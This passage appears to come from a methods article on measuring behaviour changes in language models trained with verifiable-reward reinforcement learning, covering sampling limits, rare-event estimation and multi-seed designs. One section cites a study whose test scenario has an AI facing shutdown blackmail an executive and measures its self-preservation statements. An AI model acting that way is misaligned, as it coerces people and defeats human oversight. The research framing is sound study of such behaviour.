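| 5% | 0.006 | 59 |
| 1% | 0.37 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 0.90 | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 0.99 | 29,956 |

The same formula gives an upper limit on a behaviour's rate when no sample contains it. Setting $(1-p)^{100}=0.05$ gives $p\approx0.03$, so after 100 samples without the behaviour, its rate could still be as high as about 3% at 95% confidence. If a model admits doubt about its answer in 20 of 100 responses before training and in none of 100 afterwards, the samples show a clear decline but not that the behaviour is gone. Yu and colleagues define the collapse of solution methods as concentration of probability rather than removal of the methods, because a softmax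 policy generally leaves some probability on every response it could produce.

Sampling settings can hide approaches that the model could still produce. Many studies use top-p sampling, which keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen total and discards the rest. If a model opens with algebra 95% of the time and geometry 5% of the time, a top-p of 0.9 discards geometry, so it never appears however many samples are drawn. A low temperature makes geometry rarer but doesn't remove it. At 0.7, geometry's share falls from 5% to 1.5%, and the chance that 100 samples miss it rises from 0.6% to 23%. In the Countdown experiments by Zhou and Li, the late PPO model covered 10.8% of valid solutions with a top-p of 0.9 and 13.8% with no cutoff, both at a temperature of 0.7.

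Checking many behaviours together limits their typical rate more tightly than checking one. Zhou and Li drew 1,024 samples per problem from the late model and split them into halves. Of 337 ways of opening a solution that were absent from the first half, 336 were also absent from the second. A single opening absent from 512 samples could still have a rate of up to 0.58%. But if all 337 had a rate of 0.1%, about 135 should have appeared in the second half. Most must therefore be much rarer than 0.1% under the sampling settings used, though a cutoff such as top-p could have made some impossible to sample.

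### A behaviour in nearly every sample

If all 100 responses show a behaviour, its rate is at least 97% at 95% confidence. Ten thousand more samples would give a more precise rate but not the reason for it. They all come from one training run, so a chance event early in that run affects every sample. In the small policies that Lochab and colleagues trained, when equally rewarded answers started out equally likely, the random seed determined which one came to dominate.

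A habit that is common in one model's samples may not be necessary for solving the problem. After training with SimpleRL, Qwen2.5-7B began 55 of its 63 correct solutions to a GSM8K problem about a discount on streaming services by adding 10 and 10. Zhou and Li report that the entropy of its first calculation had fallen from 2.15 to 0.52 nats, or from about 8.6 effective options to 1.7. OLMo-3 7B, which also went through RLVR, solved the same problem with a first-calculation entropy of 2.43 nats. The OLMo model earned the same reward with many other starts, but someone who sampled only the Qwen model might conclude that a correctness reward favours starting with that addition.

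The comparison can't explain why only one model narrowed, but it shows that a habit's frequency is poor evidence that the reward required it. A researcher also needs to know whether the alternatives would have earned less reward, but the finished model rarely produces them.

### Scoring fixed texts

A researcher can measure the probability of a chosen text without waiting for the model to produce it. The model reads the text once, and the researcher adds up the log-probabilities of its tokens:

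$$
\log\pi(y\mid x)=\sum_t\log\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}).
$$

This works even for a text with a probability of one in a billion, but it measures the probability of only one exact wording. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses such scores to estimate how readily a model gives instructions for making dangerous substances. They note that two sentences can give the same instructions in different word orders, so a score for one does not include the other.

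Narrowing can make this problem worse. Suppose a model admits doubt in 10% of responses, using 50 wordings equally often, so each has a probability of 0.2%. Training then raises one wording to nearly 10% and reduces the other 49 almost to zero, without changing how often the model admits doubt. A researcher who measured the probability of only one of those 49 would wrongly conclude that the model had stopped admitting doubt.

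A similar problem may affect the scores that Zhou and Li gave to Countdown solutions written by a program, because the program's text was already improbable early in training. During PPO training, the token three places before the first arithmetic operator lost the most log-probability, 7.5 nats, while the token just before the operator lost only 0.9 nats. Much of the fall could therefore reflect how the program began its text rather than which number it chose.

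Adding the probabilities of several different complete responses that share a behaviour gives a tighter lower bound on its rate than any one of them gives alone. A high sum proves that the behaviour survives, but a low one may mean only that the researcher picked the wrong wordings. For a reasoning model, the complete response includes the reasoning. Scoring a final statement directly after the prompt leaves the reasoning out, so it measures the statement's probability in a context that may never occur in practice.

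### Supplying an unused opening

Supplying an opening, as in the Countdown experiments, measures how often the model succeeds after that opening, but not how often it would choose it. The late PPO model succeeded in about half its attempts from 28 openings that it no longer produced in 320 samples. It could still produce any one of these openings in up to 0.9% of its responses. If it succeeded in half of those, solutions using that opening would make up less than 0.5% of its responses.

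The text supplied to the model can reveal too much of the solution. Zhou and Li took passages from the model's own successful responses, ending each one just before the first operator in the final answer. The late model completed 61.7% of these correctly, and 99.9% when the passage included the operator. The reasoning before that point already contained much of the solution. They therefore relied on short openings written by a program, which fixed the first step without revealing the rest.

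An opening can also give the model too little. When they added only the first number after one of the model's failed attempts, the model produced the intended kind of solution 1.5% of the time, no better than with a general cue to try again. Adding a completed first calculation raised this to 21.1%. Failure after one opening is therefore weak evidence that the model can't use the approach.

Inserting text that a model would not have written may affect its output less than inserting text it would have written. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Thought Branches*, using a fictional scenario in which an AI system facing shutdown can blackmail an executive. They inserted sentences into the model's reasoning that might discourage blackmail, such as expressions of doubt. They wrote some by hand and got others by sampling many possible next sentences from the model and keeping those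 with the intended meaning. Handwritten sentences changed the blackmail rate only slightly, while the model's own sentences sometimes eliminated it. 24.5% of handwritten sentences had no effect on the surrounding text, compared with 11.4% of the model's own.

Testing an idea's influence with sentences sampled from the model is harder when the model has narrowed. If 5% of sampled sentences express doubt, a researcher needs about 20 draws on average to find one. At 0.1%, it takes about 1,000. Writing the sentence by hand may then be the only practical option. If the handwritten sentence has little effect, that could mean either that the idea has little influence or that the model ignored an unfamiliar sentence.

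### Raising the temperature

If a model chooses one of two openings 0.1% of the time at a temperature of 1, raising the temperature to 2 increases this to 3.1%. The chance of seeing that opening at least once in 100 samples rises from 10% to 96%. But the higher temperature also affects every later token. If each of the next 500 tokens has a 0.1% chance of being a mistake at a temperature of 1, the average number of these mistakes per response rises from 0.5 to about 15.

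Zhou and Li tried 20 sampling settings on the late PPO model. The table shows the five without a cutoff on unlikely tokens, plus the setting with the highest coverage. That setting excluded tokens that were far less likely than the most likely token.

| Temperature | Pass@1 | Pass@64 | Coverage of valid solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 27.7% | 40.6% | 13.8% |
| 1.0 | 26.7% | 43.2% | 14.9% |
| 1.3 | 22.2% | 44.5% | 16.9% |
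| 1.6 | 10.7% | 44.1% | 18.4% |
| 2.0 | 0.9% | 29.5% | 14.7% |
| 2.0, very unlikely tokens dropped | 23.8% | 46.7% | 19.4% |

Coverage rose with temperature until the model made too many errors to finish its solutions. Even at the best temperature, coverage stayed well below the 33.7% that the step-50 model reached at a temperature of 0.7. A behaviour that does not appear at a high temperature may still exist, because the model may start it and then make an error. Raising the temperature only for the opening tokens would reduce this problem, but it would miss behaviours that depend on a later choice.

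When a behaviour does appear, the researcher still doesn't know its normal rate. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) similarly distinguishes finding a failure from estimating its probability. Sampling at a high temperature can also produce a behaviour by accident. For example, a model may happen to write that it is unsure after its calculation has become incoherent.

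### Sampling earlier checkpoints

Earlier checkpoints show whether the behaviour was once common and when it declined. Zhou and Li took all the distinct correct expressions that the PPO model produced at step 50 and looked for them in samples from later checkpoints. On average, 72% of a problem's expressions appeared again at step 75, 48% at step 150 and 31% at step 275. This gradual decline suggests that the loss was not caused by one bad update near the end.

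Some of the apparent loss may be sampling noise. An expression that the model produces on average once in 320 samples has a 37% chance of being absent from another 320, even if the model hasn't changed. A second set of samples from step 50 would show how much of the drop to 72% is noise.

Comparing only the starting and final models can hide a behaviour that rose and then fell during training. The starting model may lack the behaviour because it hasn't learned the answer format, as in the first steps of the Countdown runs. Samples from an early checkpoint show only what the model was likely to do at that point in training. If a behaviour was common at step 50, it is worth giving the step 275 model the opening of a response that uses it, to test whether the model can still carry it out.

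### Studies that resample reasoning

Some researchers sample a model repeatedly to find which steps in its reasoning affect its answer. None of the works cited here measures how narrowing from RLVR changes the results of such studies, so the effects described below are inferences from how the methods work.

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, studied a 14-billion-parameter model that had learned from the outputs of a stronger reasoning model. For each sentence $S$ in a written solution, they generated 100 continuations that kept $S$ and 100 that started just before it, so the model could write a different sentence $T$. They then compared the final answers:

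$$
\text{importance}(S)=D_{\text{KL}}\big[\,p(\text{answer}\mid T\text{ differs in meaning from }S)\;\|\;p(\text{answer}\mid S)\,\big].
$$

A large value means that replacing the sentence changes the distribution of answers. Sentences that made plans or reconsidered earlier steps had higher importance than those that carried out calculations.

The method needs replacement sentences that differ in meaning from $S$. If only 4 of 100 replacements from a narrowed model differ, the researcher must estimate the effect of removing $S$ from four answers. With two correct and two wrong, the 95% confidence interval for accuracy runs from 7% to 93%. If no replacement differs, the researcher has no data on the importance of $S$ and cannot conclude that it is zero.

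The definition of "different" could hide this shortage. Bogdan and colleagues scored the similarity of sentences and counted a pair as different if its score was below the median for their dataset. If a study recalculated the median for a narrowed model, about half the pairs would still count as different, even if every replacement were a paraphrase. Using the median calculated before training would avoid this.

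The answers must vary as well. Bogdan and colleagues tested 1,000 problems and chose ten that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time. They also left out the part of each solution after which more than 98% of continuations gave the same answer. Macar and colleagues chose Qwen3-8B for a study of job applications because its decisions varied, and they write that their approach "hinges on variability". They used eight prompts on which the model recommended an interview 46% of the time on average.

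Selecting only prompts on which the model's answers vary makes effects easier to measure, but it limits the results to those prompts. If RLVR makes most answers nearly certain, fewer prompts qualify, and those that do may be unusual. Researchers who select prompts separately before and after training could mistake this change in prompts for a change in reasoning.

Macar and colleagues also measure resilience, the number of times they must resample a passage before an idea stops reappearing. In the blackmail scenario, statements about self-preservation disappeared after about one to four attempts, and removing them barely changed the outcome. A narrowed model might keep repeating an idea because it has few other ways to continue. High resilience would then show that the idea is hard to avoid, but not that it affects the decision. Testing for that effect requires responses in which the idea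 never reappears, and the narrowed model would produce few of them.

### Estimating rare behaviours

Jones and colleagues estimate risks across many prompts instead of sampling one prompt until the behaviour appears. For each prompt, they measure the probability $p$ that the model shows the behaviour and convert it to a score, $\psi=-\log(-\log p)$. They plot the ten highest scores against the logarithm of the fraction of prompts that score at least as high, fit a straight line, and extend it to estimate the risk for larger numbers of prompts.

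For example, suppose the most dangerous 1% of prompts have $p$ of at least 0.001, and the most dangerous 0.1% have at least 0.01. The threshold's $-\log p$ falls by a third, from 6.91 to 4.61. On a straight line, every further tenfold increase in the number of prompts lowers it by a third of its current value, so the thresholds become 0.046 for the top 0.01% and 0.13 for the top 0.001%. When the method used 900 prompts to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of its forecasts about misuse were correct to within a factor of ten.

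The method assumes that test prompts and later prompts come from the same distribution and that the ten highest scores show the shape of the tail. Narrowing could make that shape harder to measure. If training pushes most rates below 1 in 1,000, 100 samples per prompt will usually give an estimate of zero, and fewer than ten prompts may have a usable score. Jones and colleagues increased the number of samples to 500 in such cases. Scoring a fixed sentence avoids the zeros but brings back the problem of wording. A line fitted before RLVR may also not hold afterwards, because training can change the rates for some prompts much more than for others.

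Importance sampling looks for rare responses to a single prompt. The researcher samples from a second distribution $q$, called a proposal, that produces the behaviour more often, then corrects for the difference:

$$
\hat p=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf 1\{y_i\text{ shows the behaviour}\}\,\frac{\pi(y_i)}{q(y_i)}.
$$

If half the proposal's responses show the behaviour, and each is 500 times less likely under the original model, the estimate is $0.5/500=0.1\%$. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), 1,000 samples from a proposal gave estimates close to those from 10,000 ordinary samples for most prompts in StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) also uses importance sampling, as well as a method that repeatedly edits a response and accepts or rejects each edit.

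The proposal must cover every form of the behaviour. If it produces only one of two equally common forms, the estimate will usually settle at half the true rate, and more samples will make the wrong figure look more certain. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, show a related error. They tuned two proposals to find highly toxic stories, then reused the samples to estimate the rate of stories above a lower toxicity threshold. The true rate was about 0.029%, but the estimates were 0.011% and 0.012%. A researcher who built a proposal from a narrowed model's few remaining examples could underestimate the behaviour's rate in the same way.

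Instead of using a proposal, Liu and colleagues start many responses, pause at intervals, and group the unfinished texts by signs that they may lead to the behaviour. They then copy texts in small groups and discard some in large ones, adjusting the weights so that each group's total weight stays the same. Suppose 1 of 100 equally weighted texts looks promising. They might continue 50 copies of it, each with a weight of 0.0002, and 50 of the others, each with a weight of 0.0198. The estimate is the total weight of the finished responses that show the behaviour.

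The method was tested on a behaviour that occurred about 13 times in a million ordinary samples. To match the precision of ordinary sampling, it needed about half as many samples with the best grouping and more than five times as many with random grouping. The unfinished texts must therefore differ in ways that predict how they will end.

Narrowing at the start of a response could remove those differences. If a response reaches a rare behaviour through three choices, each with a 10% chance, the method can copy promising texts after each choice. If the behaviour depends entirely on a first step with a 0.1% chance, there is a 37% chance that none of 1,000 initial texts will take that step, leaving the method with nothing to copy. The estimate is still correct on average over many runs, but a single run can return zero for a behaviour the model can still produce.

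## Separating reward effects from optimizer effects in an attribution study

The claim that a reward term produced a behaviour means that the trained model would have shown the behaviour less often if the developer had removed the term and changed nothing else. Samples from the finished model can't test this, because that model was trained with the term. A test needs several training runs with the term and several without it, because training can settle by chance on one of several equally rewarded behaviours.

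### Counting runs instead of samples

Suppose two strategies earn the same reward, and each dominates in half of training runs. If a researcher trains one model with a formatting bonus and one without, the two models will end up with different strategies half the time, even if the bonus has no effect.

If the bonus has no effect and the two strategies are equally likely to win each run, three runs per condition give $2^6=64$ equally likely patterns of winners. In two of these patterns, one strategy wins every run with the bonus and the other wins every run without it, so a complete split arises by chance with probability 2/64, or about 3%. If one strategy instead wins each run with probability $w$, the probability of a complete split is $2w^3(1-w)^3$, which is largest at $w=1/2$. With five runs per condition, this probability is at most 0.2%.

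These figures hold only if the researcher chose the behaviour in advance. A researcher who compares 20 unrelated behaviours, each equally likely to win or lose, has a 47% chance of finding at least one complete split among the same six runs.

Many behaviours differ between runs in frequency instead of winning or losing outright. With $R$ runs per condition and $n$ responses from each, the standard error of the difference between two conditions is

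$$
\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{2}{R}\left(\sigma^2+\frac{f(1-f)}{n}\right)},
$$

where $f$ is the behaviour's typical frequency and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of its true frequency across runs. Take $f=0.5$, $\sigma=0.2$ and three runs per condition. With 100 responses per run, the standard error is 16.8 percentage points. With 10,000 responses per run, it is 16.3. Doubling the number of runs while keeping 100 responses per run brings it down to 11.9.

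Some behaviours can vary widely between training runs while others barely change, so a single run may be a reliable guide only to some of them. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned models to reason in Greek and spent several weeks trying to explain small differences in accuracy by the training data. They then retrained one configuration with three random seeds and got accuracies of 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%. This 7.7-point range was larger than any effect of data or training recipe they had measured. The share of responses without the requested answer line also varied, at 10%, 41% and 3%, but all three models reasoned in Greek.

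They also calculate how many runs per condition a study needs for a 90% chance of detecting a difference $\Delta$ at the 5% level:

$$
n\gtrsim 2\left(\frac{(1.96+1.28)\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2 .
$$

With the study's $\sigma$ of 4.4 points, detecting a 6.3-point effect takes about 11 runs per condition and detecting a 3.2-point effect takes about 40, more than the researchers could run.

Those runs used supervised fine-tuning, but the same problem arises in reinforcement learning. In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) used GRPO to train Qwen3-8B to decide when an assistant should speak up in a group conversation. One objective rewarded correct decisions. The other gave a 30% larger reward for a correct decision that changed when they cut the model's reasoning short. The two trained models scored 0.520 and 0.549 on macro-F1, which gives equal weight to speaking and staying silent, and the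 starting model scored 0.536. Scores varied by at least as much when they repeated training on one objective with different seeds, so they treat the three models as indistinguishable.

Three runs per condition can be enough to detect a reward effect. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) compares three rules for choosing which test cases to keep when scoring a model's programs, with three seeds per rule at 7 and 32 billion parameters. The strictest rule consistently led to more programs that exceeded their resource limits, and the differences between rules were substantially larger than the spread between seeds. Researchers have to measure that spread to know whether three runs are enough.

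### A crossed design for a length penalty

Suppose a developer adds a penalty for long responses, and the trained model almost never checks an answer by substituting it back into the equation. The penalty could be the cause, because a check takes extra tokens. But the model might have dropped the check anyway, since training without the penalty also narrows a model's behavior to a few habits.

To separate reward effects from optimizer effects, a researcher can train with the penalty on or off and with the upper clip at 0.2 or 0.28. The lower clip stays at 0.2, and all other settings stay the same, including the starting model, problems and number of updates. Six seeds for each of the four combinations make 24 runs. The researcher then samples every finished model on the same prompts at the same temperature.

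The frequencies below are invented. The starting model skips the check in 40% of its responses.

| Length penalty | Upper clip | Responses that skip the check in each run (%) | Mean (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | 0.2 | 4, 95, 7, 92, 6, 96 | 50 |
| On | 0.2 | 97, 95, 8, 96, 98, 92 | 81 |
| Off | 0.28 | 38, 44, 35, 41, 46, 36 | 40 |
| On | 0.28 | 58, 63, 55, 61, 66, 57 | 60 |

The four means give the effect of the reward penalty at each clip setting, the average effect of clipping, and the interaction between the two. The interaction is how much the penalty's effect differs between clip settings.

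| Effect | Calculation | Estimate (points) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty, upper clip 0.2 | 81 − 50 | +31 | 25 |
| Penalty, upper clip 0.28 | 60 − 40 | +20 | 2.5 |
| Penalty, average | (31 + 20) / 2 | +25.5 | 12 |
| Loosening the clip, average | ((40 − 50) + (60 − 81)) / 2 | −15.5 | 12 |
| Interaction | 31 − 20 | +11 | 25 |

The penalty's estimated effect is larger with the symmetric clip than with the looser one, but the evidence for an effect there is weak. With the symmetric clip, skipping the check dominates in five of the six runs with the penalty and three of the six without it. Randomly shuffling the penalty labels on these 12 runs would produce a gap at least this large 55% of the time. With the looser clip, every penalised run skips the check more often than every unpenalised run, and shuffling the labels would separate the two groups this completely only 0.2% of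 the time.

These data support the claim that the penalty makes the model skip checks when the upper clip is 0.28. They don't establish it for 0.2, the symmetric setting the developer used, and the size and even the sign of the interaction remain uncertain. By the formula above, detecting a 31-point effect at 0.2 would take about 40 runs per condition.

The penalty also acts differently under the two clips, which the means don't show. With the looser clip, it shifts the frequency of the check within each run, while with the symmetric clip, it changes how often each habit becomes dominant and then appears in nearly every response. If the researcher had trained only one model with the penalty and one without it, both with the symmetric clip, there would have been a 42% chance that the penalty appeared to remove the check, a 50% chance that the two models shared a habit, and an 8% chance that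 the penalty appeared to produce the check.

A real study might not find such steady results with a looser clip. When Park and colleagues removed the upper clip, coverage on MATH500 varied more between runs. The crossed design is useful because it lets researchers measure this spread instead of assuming it.

### Controls for chance, extra updates and early history

A random-reward arm replaces the whole reward with coin flips and keeps everything else the same, including both clip settings. If the check disappears in these runs too, neither the penalty nor the correctness reward is necessary for its loss. Similarly, Shao and colleagues found that random rewards made a model write more code. If the check survives, the penalty may still not be the cause, because the correctness reward alone might remove the check, so the arm with the penalty off is needed to test that possibility.

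After supervised training, Kirouane and Petrocheilos ran reinforcement learning with a verifiable reward and, as a control, with a random reward. The verifiable reward cut the share of responses without the requested answer line from 24% to 2.5%, while that share stayed flat in the control. This is evidence against the idea that further training would have fixed the format regardless of the reward.

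Rewards assigned by coin flip are an imprecise control for a length penalty, because the penalty also changes how many updates the model receives. A group whose responses are all correct normally produces no update, but it produces one when the responses receive different length penalties. GRPO rescales advantages, which makes that update large even if the penalty is small. More updates create more opportunities for clipping and for drift towards frequent answers.

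A run with shuffled length penalties would serve as a control. The trainer computes the usual length penalties for a group, then assigns them to the group's responses at random. The penalties keep the same sizes, and nearly every group still produces an update, but short responses no longer earn more on average. Any difference between the real and shuffled penalties would come from the link between length and reward, while any difference between the shuffled penalty and no penalty would come from the added noise and updates.

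Starting runs from the same checkpoint controls for what happened earlier in training. The researcher copies the full training state, as Park and colleagues did to isolate clipping in a single update, then continues some copies with the penalty and others without it. Over longer runs, the copies drift apart as they sample different responses, so each condition needs several copies with different sampling seeds. The spread among copies that differ only in their seed shows how much chance contributes after the split.

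Because all the branches start from the same checkpoint, neither the starting model nor a chance event before the split can explain a consistent difference between conditions. But the result applies only to that checkpoint. If a chance event early in training had already made the check rare, it would be rare at the start of every branch. A claim about training in general requires checkpoints from several independent runs.

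The timing of the split also matters, because a late branch can miss the penalty's effect. Suppose the penalty has already reduced the check to 0.1% of responses. A group of eight responses then contains a check only about 0.8% of the time, so the model may keep skipping it long after the researcher removes the penalty. Branches with and without the penalty would behave alike, even though the penalty caused the habit. Branching from several points in the run can show when removing the penalty stops making a difference.

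### Response length and the loss formula

Researchers gave the reward too much credit for growth in response length. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which was trained by reinforcement learning without a supervised stage first, wrote longer responses as its accuracy rose. Many researchers took this as a sign that the correctness reward had led the model to reason more deeply. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) traced part of such growth to GRPO's loss formula, which divides each response's contribution by its number of tokens.

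In the earlier group with two correct responses out of eight, each wrong response has an advantage of −0.58. Dividing by length gives each token a weight of −0.0058 in a 100-token wrong response and −0.00058 in a 1,000-token one, so training discourages each token of the longer response only a tenth as strongly. Among correct responses, the same division favours short ones because each of their tokens gets a larger share of the positive advantage.

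Liu and colleagues removed GRPO's division by response length and by the standard deviation of rewards, and called the result Dr. GRPO. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with each version on the same 0-or-1 reward. Responses grew longer as the reward rose under both, so the length division can't explain all the growth. But under GRPO, responses kept getting longer even as the reward improved more slowly. Dr. GRPO largely prevented this and made incorrect responses much shorter.

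This comparison changes two divisions in the formula at once. Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to problems that the model nearly always or nearly never solves. With 16 responses, the divisor is 0.24 when one is correct and 0.5 when eight are, so advantages on the harder problem are scaled up about twice as much. A crossed design would remove each division separately.

Replication by other groups did not rule out the formula as a cause. Some had used PPO, whose published objective does not divide by length, but Liu and colleagues found that all five open-source PPO implementations they examined did. Groups that thought they were using different algorithms could therefore have reproduced the same bias.

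The effect of the division depends on the rest of the algorithm. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that it is modest in GRPO, where the contributions of correct and incorrect responses roughly balance, and stronger in GSPO, which clips whole responses. The paper also notes that high accuracy favours shorter responses and low accuracy favours longer ones. A stricter verifier could then lengthen responses by lowering accuracy, even though it never rewards length, and the increase would result from the reward and the loss formula together.

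Other evidence points to updates on wrong answers. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) reports that supervised training on both correct and incorrect responses produced longer outputs than training on correct ones alone. In *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026), incorrect responses from Qwen3-1.7B-Base tended to be longer than correct ones under GRPO's averaging. That pattern fits the length bias, but hard problems could also produce long, wrong answers.

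Some conclusions hold even with the corrected formula. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) compares training on correct responses with training on incorrect ones. The length division could distort this comparison, but repeating the experiments with the corrected version of GRPO produced the same performance trends.

Researchers had also credited reinforcement learning with self-reflection, in which a model stops to reconsider its work. Liu and colleagues sampled DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model from which DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, and found that its responses contained phrases such as "wait" and "Aha" before any reinforcement learning. R1-Zero reflected more often, so training may have amplified this behavior but did not create it. Responses with more reflection were not necessarily more accurate.

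### Output format and the pretraining data

The loss formula affects response length. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) instead studied the influence of the starting model, which most researchers can't vary because developers rarely publish their pretraining data. They trained models of 150 million and 1 billion parameters from scratch on known mixtures of mathematical text, including up to three sets of worked solutions with recognisable formats. TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct1 each use a different style of code, and OpenMathInstruct2 uses ordinary prose.

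They then applied PPO on GSM8K with an ordinary correctness reward. The models usually converged on a single format, often within one pass through the training problems. The format they converged on varied even though the reward stayed the same, so a finished model alone is not enough to conclude that the reward favoured its format.

| Model and pretraining solutions | Before reinforcement learning | Format that came to dominate |
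|---|---|---|
| 150 million; TinyGSM and four passes over OpenMathInstruct1 | 62% OpenMathInstruct1, 28% TinyGSM | TinyGSM |
| 150 million; TinyGSM and eight passes over OpenMathInstruct1 | Similar shares; TinyGSM more accurate | OpenMathInstruct1 |
| 150 million; all three sets | Mixed formats | TinyGSM |
| 1 billion; all three sets | Prose least common; TinyGSM more accurate | Prose |

In the first row, the initially less common format became dominant. In the second, the less accurate format did, and overall accuracy fell. In most of their experiments, the format that was most accurate at the start became dominant, as expected if the reward determines which one does, but the exceptions show that neither initial frequency nor initial accuracy determines the outcome. The contrast between the first two rows would be stronger evidence about the effect of the pretraining data if the same format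 became dominant across several seeds in each row, because chance can change the result when formats are closely matched.

Zhao and colleagues also varied the training method. Raising the KL penalty weight from 0.001 to 0.01 preserved some prose responses at about the same pass@1. GRPO, like PPO, converged on one format, but less stably. Expert iteration, which samples solutions and fine-tunes the original model on the correct ones, shifted only mildly towards one format. It also reached lower accuracy, so the comparison doesn't show that it would preserve more formats at equal accuracy.

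One model that had seen only TinyGSM solutions lost diversity in a smaller way. It went from mixing single and double quotation marks around the comments in its code to using one kind consistently. The choice of quotation mark does not affect whether the answer is correct, so the correctness reward is unlikely to explain the change.

### When only the released model is available

Researchers who can't repeat the training can still measure how often the released model shows a behaviour. If the starting model is also public, they can measure how that frequency changed, as Liu and colleagues did for self-reflection. If a behaviour was already common before reinforcement learning, the reward can't have created it, although it may have made it more frequent.

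If the developer has published the reward formula, a researcher can test whether a term favours the behaviour, for example by deleting the check from responses that contain one and scoring both versions. Suppose the check takes 60 tokens and the penalty is 0.001 per token. Deleting it raises the reward by 0.06. If the model finds and corrects an error in 3% of its checks, always skipping them lowers the average correctness reward by 0.03 but still raises the average complete reward by 0.03.

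This shows that the penalty could have produced the habit, but not that it did. The size of the habit doesn't settle the question, because a small reward difference can have a very large effect. Under a weak KL penalty, for example, a bonus of 0.01 multiplied an answer's odds by $e^{10}$. If an answer earns the same reward with and without the habit, no reward term favours the habit directly, but a term could still favour it indirectly by rewarding something that tends to accompany it.

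Comparing released models again raises the problem of counting runs. *Inference-Time Diversity in RL-Trained Lean Theorem Provers* (2026) compares V1.5-RL, trained with reinforcement learning, to Goedel-Prover-SFT, trained with supervised fine-tuning. Both models write mathematical proofs for a computer to check. Each model made 16 attempts per theorem, and the experiment used three sampling seeds.

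Across three seeds, the number of theorems V1.5-RL solved varied by ±1.5 with a fixed prompt and ±5.6 with varied prompts. For the supervised model, the spread was ±6.7 with a fixed prompt and ±2.5 with varied prompts. With every seed, varying the prompts increased the number of theorems V1.5-RL solved and reduced the number the supervised model solved.

With three seeds, this is good evidence that these two models differ. However, the seeds repeat only the sampling, not the training, so the comparison has one trained model of each kind. Reinforcement learning may explain the difference, but so may the models' training data or chance in either training run. Finding the same contrast in released models from more developers would strengthen the case for reinforcement learning, though those models would also differ from one another in more than their reward.
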